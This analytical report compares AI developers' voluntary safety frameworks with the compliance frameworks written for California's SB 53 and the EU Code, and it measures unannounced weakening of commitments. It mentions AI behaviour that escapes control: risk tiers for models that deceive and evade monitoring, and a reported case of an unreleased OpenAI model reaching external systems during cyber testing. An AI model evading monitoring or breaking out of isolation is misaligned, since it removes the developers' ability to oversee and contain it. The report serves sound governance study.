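METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six Seoul signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR treats IBM and Samsung separately, because IBM has only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung's document concerns on-device AI. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) count all eight companies, out of twenty signatories, as having broken their commitment. The eight include the only Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu.

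In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed domestic safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes these as very similar to the Seoul text on testing for severe threats and on transparency. The commitments have led to few public documents. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. They also mention reports that DeepSeek tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking without releasing the results. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a detailed framework as a model for other developers to adopt.

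None of these companies appears to be breaking a law that applies at the American threshold. OpenAI and xAI, the only developers on Epoch AI's list, have both published frameworks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53's heavier duties apply to five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The estimate is loose, since Brookings also writes that no existing model meets the threshold, which contradicts Epoch AI's figures. Every company that either source names as covered had a framework by February 2025.

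This limits what SB 53 could have done. The law could lead a company to adopt its first framework only if it covered a company that didn't have one, and no such company is known in California. Zhu's collection, assembled about eight months after SB 53 took effect, still contains the same twelve developers. But Zhu started with the companies that had published after Seoul and may have missed a newcomer.

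Some Chinese developers may have models that exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. None of the Chinese companies named above has signed the Code. One that offers such a model in the EU would have to satisfy the AI Office in another way, and the public might never learn whether it had.

### Did the law move late adopters more?

Judging roughly by Zhu's version dates, the seven companies that waited until February 2025 to publish a framework were no more likely to update it after the EU duties began than the five that published in 2023 and 2024. If legal pressure matters most for reluctant companies, the late adopters should have changed more. Between August 2, 2025, when the duties began, and September 2026, three of the five early adopters (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Naver) published a new version of their main framework, as did three of the seven late adopters (Meta, Microsoft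 and xAI). Amazon, Cohere, G42 and NVIDIA still had only their February 2025 texts. The late adopters' frameworks also covered nearly as many of METR's nine elements, averaging 7.1 against 7.8 for the early adopters, a difference much smaller than the spread within each group.

The evidence that legal duties influenced late adopters comes mostly from xAI. xAI marked its first framework as a draft, along with the version it posted ten days later. It then published nothing further for six months, despite The Midas Project's criticism. The first version without the draft label is dated August 20, 2025, eighteen days after the EU duties began. The next is dated December 30, 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. In that version, xAI changed the title from "Risk Management Framework" to "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", which is close to the statute's term, "frontier AI framework".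 xAI could have published the August version to fulfill its Seoul pledge late, but the December date is very hard to explain without California's law.

So the law probably made xAI finish and retitle a document that it had already drafted under a voluntary promise. This is a real effect on the documents of one of the two developers with models estimated to be above the American threshold, but it doesn't establish a pattern among late adopters. Seven of the twelve first versions followed a single deadline, so they are closer to one observation than to seven. The late group also includes a chipmaker, two cloud providers and a social media company, and the differences between these businesses could affect how each responds to a regulator. Most importantly, these companies were late for a voluntary deadline. No company in the table waited for a legal one, so the table can't show whether a legal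 deadline would have moved a company that had resisted every earlier request.

The rush before SB 53 also included Anthropic, the earliest adopter. It issued a Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. The document is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic did not change that month.

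## Legal compliance frameworks compared with the voluntary policies

Anthropic and OpenAI now each publish two safety frameworks, one to satisfy the law and one as the company's own policy. Anthropic supplemented its Responsible Scaling Policy with a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI supplemented its Preparedness Framework with a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Comparing each company's two frameworks is the most direct way to look for existing practice relabelled as legal compliance. A measure that appears in both was probably company policy already. A measure that appears only in the compliance framework may have been added because of the law, at least on paper. One that appears only in the voluntary framework is a promise that the company has not clearly made to any regulator.

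Both companies say their compliance frameworks largely describe what they already do. Anthropic wrote that much of its document reflects "practices we've followed for years", and pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy and system cards. It had earlier endorsed SB 53, expecting the bill to formalize what it and many competitors were doing, and had described the frameworks required by the European Code as building on its own policy. OpenAI (2026) introduced its document as explaining how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements", and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

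Both companies have reason to understate the law's effect. A company that credited the law with a new safeguard would be admitting that it had lacked that safeguard before, and Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because the law avoided unnecessary burdens. Still, the documents mostly support the companies' accounts.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, quotes Anthropic's compliance framework as it stood in March 2026. The framework's definition of the risks it covers is close to the one in SB 53, whereas Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for much worse outcomes,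 such as threats to human existence.

The table combines the institute's quotations with Zhu's extracts from the July 2026 version and Anthropic's summaries of its revisions.

| Subject | Where it appears | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Both | Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in both documents within two weeks |
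| Sabotage, loss of control and automated AI research | Both | The compliance framework follows the voluntary policy's threshold for automated research |
| Cyberattacks | Tiers in the compliance framework | The voluntary policy's published revision history mentions no cyber threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | Compliance framework only | Provisional tiers since March 2026 |
| Models in internal use | Both | Some uses in the compliance framework; regular risk reports in the voluntary policy |
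| Independent security reviews | Compliance framework only, since February 2026 | Previously a more detailed commitment in the voluntary policy |
| Outside experts | Both | Consultation on risks in the compliance framework; external review of risk reports in the voluntary policy |
| Response to safety incidents | Compliance framework only | The voluntary policy has no section on it |
| Regular public reports on whether to continue development | Voluntary policy only | Every three to six months |
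| Rules for revision | Both | A 30-day deadline in the compliance framework; marked-up versions for most revisions of the voluntary policy |

The dates of the revisions show that Anthropic makes its decisions about thresholds in the voluntary policy first, then carries them into the compliance framework. It has revised the framework three times, each time shortly after a new version of the voluntary policy. The revision of March 2, 2026, came six days after version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, that of June 8 came 13 days after version 3.3, and that of July 24 came 16 days after version 3.4. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) explains that version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The June entry in the compliance framework's changelog, which Zhu reproduces, gives the same reason in the same words.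 According to the July entry, Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research to align with the voluntary policy.

This sequence of changes is consistent with Anthropic relabelling its existing practice as legal compliance. If the law were determining Anthropic's thresholds, changes would appear first in the compliance framework and then in the voluntary policy.

Security reviews moved in the opposite direction. Until February 2026 the voluntary policy committed Anthropic to develop plans for auditing its security programme, including sample checks of whether controls worked and tests by well-known outside attackers. Version 3.0 dropped that passage. Zhu found that the closest counterpart is in the compliance framework, which says Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has outsiders review them. This wording is much less specific, but California can enforce the framework.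 The comparison relies on the July text, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic added this wording when it shortened the voluntary policy.

The compliance framework is weaker than the voluntary policy on models that only Anthropic's staff use. It applies mainly to models released to customers, and Future of Life Institute quotes a passage that leaves other internal uses to separate processes "that are in development". The voluntary policy's Risk Reports appear every three to six months whether or not Anthropic releases anything, can cover internal models, and explain how the company decided whether to continue development. Anthropic may have been building the unfinished processes to meet SB 53's duty to summarise internal risks, although it had its own reasons to do so as its models became more capable.

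The voluntary policy also has more developed provisions for outside review, none of which California's law requires. The contents list of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, includes a section on how external reviewers are chosen, what access they get and what they must examine. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request these reviews and approve the reviewer.

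### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI published its compliance framework on May 28, 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. Zhu's collection contains no earlier compliance document from OpenAI, so until then the Preparedness Framework was apparently the company's only published text that could have met California's framework duty. If so, the new document may have reduced what the state can enforce, since OpenAI now names it as its SB 53 framework and describes the Preparedness Framework as the company's own approach.

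OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of the new laws. It is also the public summary of a fuller framework for the European Code. The AI Office may therefore have firmer or more detailed commitments from OpenAI than the public can read.

| Subject | Where it appears | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Both | The compliance tiers name only chemical and biological threats |
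| Cyberattacks | Both | Three tiers in the compliance framework |
| Loss of control | Both for AI self-improvement | OpenAI calls its tiers for other loss-of-control risks exploratory |
| Harmful manipulation | Compliance framework only | No tiers |
| No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable | Both | OpenAI judges what is acceptable |
| Explicit halt to development at the highest capability level | Voluntary policy only | Lasts until safeguards meet a stricter standard |
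| Adjusted safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them | Voluntary policy only | No equivalent in the compliance framework |
| Models in internal use | Both | The compliance framework covers only some cases |
| Security controls | Both | The compliance framework lists certifications and types of control |
| Outside evaluators | Both | Optional in each |
| Safety incidents and reports to authorities | Compliance framework only | No deadlines of its own; refers to those in the law |
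| Six-monthly decision on updating a model's risk report | Compliance framework only | Applies to the most capable models |
| Rules for revision | Both | Both have used or promised changelogs; the 30-day deadline is in the compliance framework |

The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The compliance framework adopts the statutory figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so its threshold is at least 20 times lower for deaths and at least 100 times lower for damage.

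Adopting the law's definition of a catastrophe was a large change, but it has not visibly led OpenAI to act earlier, with less capable models. The capability tiers in its compliance framework hardly differ from those in its Preparedness Framework. The Future of Life Institute explains that in the Preparedness Framework, "High" means that a model increases existing routes to severe harm, while "Critical" means that it opens new ones. Tiers 2 and 3 of the compliance framework follow the same division. In biology, for example, a tier 2 model helps a novice make a known threat, and a tier 3 model helps an expert develop a new one.

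The definition of loss of control has a similar problem. It includes autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. That list comes from SB 53, but the rest of the section doesn't rely on it. The tiers that follow describe a model's autonomy and its ability to deceive and evade monitoring, and they mention none of those crimes.

Some of OpenAI's choices look like careful legal drafting. Under SB 53, large developers must address catastrophic risk from internal use generally, and the law gives models that circumvent oversight as one example. OpenAI's framework applies to internal models only "in some cases" and only for that kind of risk. It also says that OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators. Under the European Code, developers should generally use such evaluators, and METR (2026) notes that the Code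 recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access.

Other parts of the compliance framework are substantive. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. SB 53 turns this voluntary promise into a legal one. A breach would be hard to prove, because OpenAI decides what is acceptable through what it calls a "holistic judgment". But a record showing that OpenAI's staff had found a risk unacceptable and the company had released the model anyway would be serious evidence.

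The clearest additions are to internal processes. The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which is responsible for EU compliance, oversee systemic risk for European purposes. OpenAI's lawyers supervise revisions to the framework, and material changes go to those directors and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Every six months OpenAI must decide whether the risk reports on its most capable models need updating. These arrangements follow the structure of the European rules and would have little purpose without them. The document doesn't show how much work the OpenAI Ireland directors do, or whether they have ever disagreed with a decision made in San Francisco.

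The plan OpenAI describes for detecting, investigating and reporting safety incidents is harder to date, because the company could have written it before or after SB 53. OpenAI also says it has applied a safety margin by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Companies were already doing that in 2025, before the law took effect.

Outsiders can compare at least one statement in the security chapter with events, namely that OpenAI runs its models in isolated environments and restricts their outbound network access by default. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was tightening that isolation after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing. "By default" leaves room for exceptions, so the incident doesn't by itself establish a breach.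 OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. After concluding that its rules were out of date, it turned first to its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, and began preparing a new version.

### Harmful manipulation as a possible addition

Most subjects in the compliance frameworks have a counterpart in the voluntary policies, but harmful manipulation has none at either company. It is therefore the best available example of a risk that a developer may have listed because a law required it.

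| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI publishes version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, without persuasion among the tracked risks |
| July 10, 2025 | The European Commission publishes the Code of Practice, which names harmful manipulation |
| September 22, 2025 | Google DeepMind publishes version 3.0 of its framework, which includes harmful manipulation |
| March 2, 2026 | Anthropic introduces provisional tiers for harmful manipulation |
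| May 28, 2026 | OpenAI lists harmful manipulation in its compliance framework |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can begin to fine developers |

Marchetti (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, writes that the Preparedness Framework had dropped manipulation the year before. The category was actually persuasion, which overlaps with manipulation but is not identical to it, since a model can persuade someone with good arguments. OpenAI's 2026 definition of manipulation concerns the strategic distortion of human behaviour, with influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI therefore stopped tracking persuasion and, 13 months later, listed a related risk under the Code's name for it, rather than simply restoring the old category.

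That name comes from the Code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the four risks that signatories must always consider: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. METR lists the same four and shows that California's SB 53 does not include manipulation. New York and Illinois copied California's list, so if a law prompted OpenAI's addition, it was the European one.

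Meta refused to sign the Code, which makes it a useful comparison. According to Future of Life Institute, its April 2026 framework covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control, and mentions nuclear and radiological risks and physical autonomy as emerging fields. It does not list manipulation, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all signed the Code, now do. Four companies are too few to prove much, and Meta must still comply with the AI Act by other means. But if the three signatories had added manipulation only because their models were becoming more persuasive, Meta would have had much the same reason to add it.

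The addition changes practice more at some companies than at others. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation and describes its approach as exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better response than testing beforehand, because the harm comes from how people use a model. This is a reasonable argument for influence operations. A political post that may be harmless on its own becomes harmful when 10,000 coordinated accounts post variations of it, and a test of one model's answers would miss that harm.

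Under the Code, however, signatories should set clear and measurable thresholds for every systemic risk they identify, and OpenAI's public document has none for manipulation. OpenAI may have given the AI Office a fuller version. Judging by the public version, the Code led OpenAI to add manipulation to its list of risks but not to commit to testing for it.

When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it named weapons, cyberattacks, and sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. The March revision added tiers for manipulation, which the changelog calls "nascent". Anthropic had signed the Code months earlier, so the tiers were not an immediate response, but they appeared well before the Commission could impose fines.

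Google DeepMind acted earlier and put manipulation in its main framework, while OpenAI and Anthropic confined it to separate legal documents. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind's current version treats manipulation as one of three kinds of misuse, along with weapons and cyberattacks. Google added it 74 days after the Commission published the Code. The timing fits a response to the Code, but Google DeepMind could have been planning the change for longer, and its place in the main framework ties it less clearly to legal compliance. The Code's influence is therefore easiest to see at OpenAI, where the addition has the least content.

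### Developers with a single framework

Zhu's collection contains no separate compliance framework from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI. Each has one main public framework, which presumably has to serve as both company policy and, where the laws apply, its public legal document. Relabelling is harder to detect without a second text for comparison, although the revisions to these frameworks contain some evidence.

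In the most explicit example of a law's effect, Microsoft halved how often it promises to discuss improvements to its framework. The February 2025 version promised a discussion every six months, and the February 2026 version promises one at least every 12 months. Microsoft wrote in its changelog, quoted by Zhu, that it adjusted the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the European Code both call for a yearly review, so the new promise matches the legal minimum, though Microsoft can still hold the discussion more often.

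xAI's framework changed in a similar way. The December 2025 version set a numerical condition for deployment: on a benchmark called MASK, which tests honesty, a model had to be dishonest in fewer than half of cases. In June 2026 xAI replaced this with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each systemic risk, with a margin of security. Those are the European Code's concepts, and xAI published the new version 33 days before the Commission could begin to fine developers. It gave no explanation, so the motive is a guess. An enforceable number is an obvious liability, though, and "acceptable" is much easier to defend than a score.

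Meta, by contrast, expanded the list of risks its framework covers. The first version covered two areas, cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The April 2026 version added loss of control, which California's SB 53 names as a catastrophic risk. Meta's list now matches the main subjects of SB 53 more closely than those of the European Code, which is consistent with its refusal to sign the Code. Meta may also have added loss of control because models were more autonomous in 2026 than in early 2025.

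Google also revised its framework in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute credits it with better coverage of misalignment and internal deployment, both of which relate to subjects in the new laws. But Google DeepMind had updated its framework regularly before any of those laws applied, and the text does not attribute these changes to legislation.

Amazon's only public framework is still the one from February 2025, though as a signatory of the Code it may have given the AI Office something newer. If SB 53's framework duty applies to Amazon, the company is relying on a document it wrote for the Seoul pledge, which would be a clear case of relabelling existing practice as legal compliance.

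### Which promises a regulator can enforce

Dividing promises between two documents matters because the law treats them differently. METR notes that a developer that breaks a framework published under SB 53 can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each said publicly which document is their SB 53 framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires it to halt development at the highest capability level. If OpenAI failed to do so, California would first have to show that this promise was part of the company's legal framework, and OpenAI could argue that it was not.

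A company that claimed to follow a voluntary safety policy while ignoring it might break SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the company would still be free to change the policy, and the state would have to prove deception, which is harder than proving that a company missed a step in its own published procedure.

A company can have innocent reasons to keep its voluntary policy separate from its compliance framework. The laws define catastrophe more broadly than the companies do, and OpenAI notes that its voluntary policy, unlike its compliance framework, doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, so it can cover a dangerous model that falls below them. That difference will matter more as algorithms improve. A company may also want to try out an ambitious commitment before it risks a fine for failing to meet it. The revisions at Microsoft and xAI suggest what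 can happen when a company has only one document.

OpenAI probably also wrote a separate compliance document to limit its liability. If it had needed a second document only to handle different definitions, it could have copied its strongest commitments into both. Instead, it left out the explicit halt to development, the most burdensome commitment to honour. It also left out the clause that lets it adjust safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous model without them, an omission that favours the public. Both omissions are consistent with OpenAI's description of the document as meeting a legal baseline.

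In December 2025, Anthropic made a stronger claim for the law, writing that SB 53 would ensure that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments as models improved or competition increased. But Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary in the same announcement, and in February 2026 it removed its unilateral promise to pause from that policy. Anthropic did not do this quietly, since it announced the change and explained why. The change still shows that the legal protection is narrow, because SB 53 protects only what a company chooses to put in its compliance framework, and only until the company revises it.

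The public can follow changes to Anthropic's voluntary policy more easily than changes to its legal compliance framework. Every version of the Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 is available on Anthropic's website, with marked-up copies for most revisions. The compliance framework's changelog lists four versions, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the portal where it published them. Readers can see that Anthropic revised its tiers in March and June 2026, but they can't compare the old and new tiers there. If California accused Anthropic of breaking its framework in January 2026, the public could not use the portal to read the version in force at the time.

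## Studies that score frameworks and count their revisions

Developers based their compliance frameworks largely on policies they already had, so what the laws protect depends on how much those policies promised and whether developers leave the promises in place. One study scored the frameworks as they stood before SB 53 took effect, and another traced how individual commitments changed between versions.

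### How much the frameworks promised before SB 53

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI compared the twelve published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. Scores on each criterion run from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

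Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best provision on each criterion from among the twelve would have scored 54%, so most companies could have strengthened their own frameworks by copying provisions from the others.

The frameworks did best on how a company decides whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. Some companies also described their security in detail, and Amazon scored 74% for nearly three pages on measures such as encryption standards. But no company scored above 10% on searching for unidentified kinds of risk, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

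The low scores partly reflect demanding criteria, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. They also scored only what companies wrote, so a careful company with a vague document scores badly. G42, whose framework SaferAI co-wrote, came third with 24%, and Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection. Rankings also depend heavily on what a scorecard includes. Meta and Google DeepMind score 21% and 20% here, but they score 5% and 20% on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts conduct outside the frameworks.

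All the scored texts predate SB 53, so the scores are most useful as a baseline. SaferAI keeps its criteria fixed, and anyone could apply them to the 2026 versions of the frameworks. Scores from AI Lab Watch or the Future of Life Institute's index can't be compared with that baseline, because they cover much more than frameworks. SB 53 does not require a large developer with a median framework to raise its score. Amazon, which has not publicly revised its framework, scored 18%.

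### Counting changes that developers did not explain

A score describes a framework on one date. Zhu instead followed individual commitments, meaning any statement that binds the developer to a practice, however loosely. The collection contains 43 framework files from the twelve developers, including files that a developer replaced without changing the version label. Seven had published at least two labelled versions, and Zhu traced 710 old and new commitments across twelve of their revisions.

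A change counts as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its trigger, who carries it out, how firmly it binds, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Zhu then checked each material change against the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. The account identifies a change fully if it shows that the specific commitment changed and in which direction. It identifies a change partially if it mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance. All other material changes are classified as silent.

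The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account fails to identify. The strict version counts partially identified changes as failures, and the lenient version does not. Microsoft's revision of February 2026, for example, made 21 material changes. Its changelog fully identified 3, partially identified 5 and omitted 13:

strict rate = (13 + 5) ÷ 21 = 86%

lenient rate = 13 ÷ 21 = 62%

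One of the five partial cases is a change that halved the scheduled frequency of discussions about improving the framework. In the changelog, the developer mentioned only "adjusting" the schedule, so a reader would not have known that the discussions could become less frequent.

Developers published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions. Across those eight, 64% of material changes were not fully identified (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%), or 30% on the lenient count. xAI published no account of its four revisions, so these figures exclude them. If all 88 of xAI's material changes were counted as unidentified, the 64% figure would rise to 71%.

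The table lists the revisions in date order. The last column counts only existing commitments that a developer weakened, removed or moved to another document.

| Revision | Date of new version | Material changes | Strict silent rate | Share of changed commitments weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | 79 | 56% | 82% |
| xAI second draft | February 20, 2025 | 1 | No account | 100% |
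| OpenAI 2 | April 15, 2025 | 42 | 57% | 94% |
| xAI first final version | August 20, 2025 | 34 | No account | 63% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | 32 | 75% | 74% |
| xAI retitled version | December 30, 2025 | 9 | No account | 25% |
| Microsoft 2026 | February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 69% |
| Anthropic 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | 86 | 67% | 93% |
| Meta 2 | April 7, 2026 | 81 | 67% | 46% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | 27 | 48% | 38% |
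| xAI 2026 | June 30, 2026 | 44 | No account | 71% |
| Naver 2.0 | July 7, 2026 | 24 | 71% | 73% |

Some of the unannounced changes matter for safety. In 2023, OpenAI committed to keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments. In 2025, it replaced this commitment with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this. Google DeepMind defined one threshold for automated AI research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020–2024 rates. Version 3.0 dropped the number and referred only to historical rates, while the announcement described the definitions as sharper.

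### How far to trust the counts

Zhu reports that 75% of changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. Zhu counted changes that went in both directions as weakenings, and leaving out those mixed cases lowers the share to 70%. The frameworks were also growing longer, and both figures exclude 173 new commitments. If each new commitment counts as a strengthening, the 230 weakenings make up 48% of all material changes.

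Developers also tended to describe weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings, though they omitted the two about as often. On the strict count, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient count, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference on the strict count appears in seven of the eight revisions, though some of those contain only two or four strengthenings. The significance test treats every change as independent, although changes in one revision share authors and a changelog. Zhu avoids that assumption when comparing types of changelog.

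The coding is a larger problem, because Claude models did the first pass and the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only human coder. When two further Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, they agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material. Agreement on whether the developer had announced a change was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The strict rate therefore looks fairly stable, while the lenient rate depends heavily on how a coder reads vague changelogs. Claude models also coded the documents of their own developer, Anthropic, although Anthropic's rates are close to the average.

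The strict rate also depends on the unit counted. A changelog may mention that a section on safeguards has changed without listing the six commitments inside it. Counting by section instead of by commitment lowers the rate to 49%. There is no comparison with other industries, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high for a corporate safety policy.

### Revisions before and after the legal dates

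Developers did not become more open about their revisions after the legal duties began. Of the twelve revisions Zhu studied, eight came with an account, three from before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and five from after. The strict silent rate was 60% in the earlier group and 67% in the later one. Across all twelve, the share of changed commitments that developers weakened fell from 78% to 72%. Splitting the data at August 2, 2025, when the EU duties began, gives a similar pattern, with the silent rate rising from 56% to 68% and the share of weakenings falling from 87% to 70%.

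These comparisons mostly reflect which companies revised their frameworks in each period. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind published accounts of revisions both before and after January 1, 2026. Anthropic's silent rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. SB 53 probably didn't apply to two of the five later revisions, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is not its framework under that law and Naver has no model known to exceed the compute threshold. Excluding those two changes little, since the remaining three, by Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, have a combined silent rate of 66%.

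Google DeepMind's improvement is the most likely to have been caused by law. In September 2025 it described its revision in an announcement, but in April 2026 it included an itemised list of changes in the framework itself. The European Code, which Google signed, requires a changelog explaining how and why a framework has changed. However, the Code's duties had already begun by September 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing itemised changelogs before any such duty existed.

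The clearest case of a framework being weakened near a legal date is xAI's, which the company finished 18 days after the EU duties began, possibly because of them. Stelling and colleagues found that the finished version was weaker than the draft in several respects. xAI dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and it changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately into a statement that it "may" do so. It also removed specific capability thresholds, including cyber thresholds that its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had exceeded.

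Developers' frameworks have not shrunk, which is evidence against a general retreat from enforceable promises. The six revisions before SB 53 added 52 commitments in total, and the six after it added 121. Meta added 57 of those 121, in the only framework it has that California can enforce. Many of the additions may describe existing practice, which Zhu counts as a commitment, but a company trying to minimise its liability would have had good reason to leave them out.

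### What the 30-day rule requires

One sentence of SB 53 is the main legal obstacle to weakening a framework in California. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a large frontier developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not define a material modification or set a test for the justification, which could be a single sentence saying the company no longer considers a safeguard necessary.

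The developer doesn't need approval or have to give advance notice to change its framework. A company that removes a test from its framework on March 1 and releases a model without that test on March 2 would have until March 31 to publish the new text and its reason for the change. The statute doesn't specify which version binds the company in the meantime.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company can discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy". But under SB 53, a covered developer can't lawfully change its framework without comment, as Meta did in March 2025 when it posted a changed file under the same version number. Zhu found that Meta had narrowed the range of models the framework covered and altered the condition for withholding a model. SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements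 about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company would be taking a legal risk if it cited new research when its real motive was a competitor's release date.

Meta's revision of April 2026 is a fair test of the rule, since Meta has a single framework and Brookings names it among the companies that SB 53 covers. Meta had promised not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, and to reduce the risk to a moderate level. Under the new version, it can deploy such a model if it has strong evidence that its safeguards bring the risk down to that level. Its changelog records the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The law did not stop Meta from loosening its promise, but the public could see the change. It is unclear whether Meta would have been as open without the law, but OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily announced some of the weakenings in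 their own frameworks.

xAI's revision of June 30, 2026, looks more like a breach. Zhu traced 44 material changes, including 24 weakenings, and found no changelog, post or other explanation. If xAI's revenue passed $500 million in 2025, it owed the public a justification by July 30. Zhu may have missed one, and xAI could argue about what "material" means. That argument would be difficult, because one of the changes replaced xAI's numerical limit on dishonest answers with a general standard.

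A company can follow the rule by explaining why it revised its framework, but readers may still have to compare two long documents to find which commitments changed. Zhu proposes that the law require a list of every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy would come close to this. Zhu traced only one revision that had a marked-up copy, from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's policy. The copy showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries left two of them unclear or unmentioned.

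### Anthropic's pause commitment

In December 2025, Anthropic claimed that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. On February 24, 2026, 54 days after the law took effect, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the old policy, it had implied that it would stop training or deploying models whenever it could not keep the risks acceptable. It now promises to delay development as needed only if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over competitors.

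Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most quick tests, so it could not confidently claim that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that better models were out before the results came in. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, it thought one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, and it cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

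Competition connects these reasons. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

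Critics took the change as proof that such promises are worthless. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. The counterargument is that the promise was always weaker than it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Since its second version, the policy had also included a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection.

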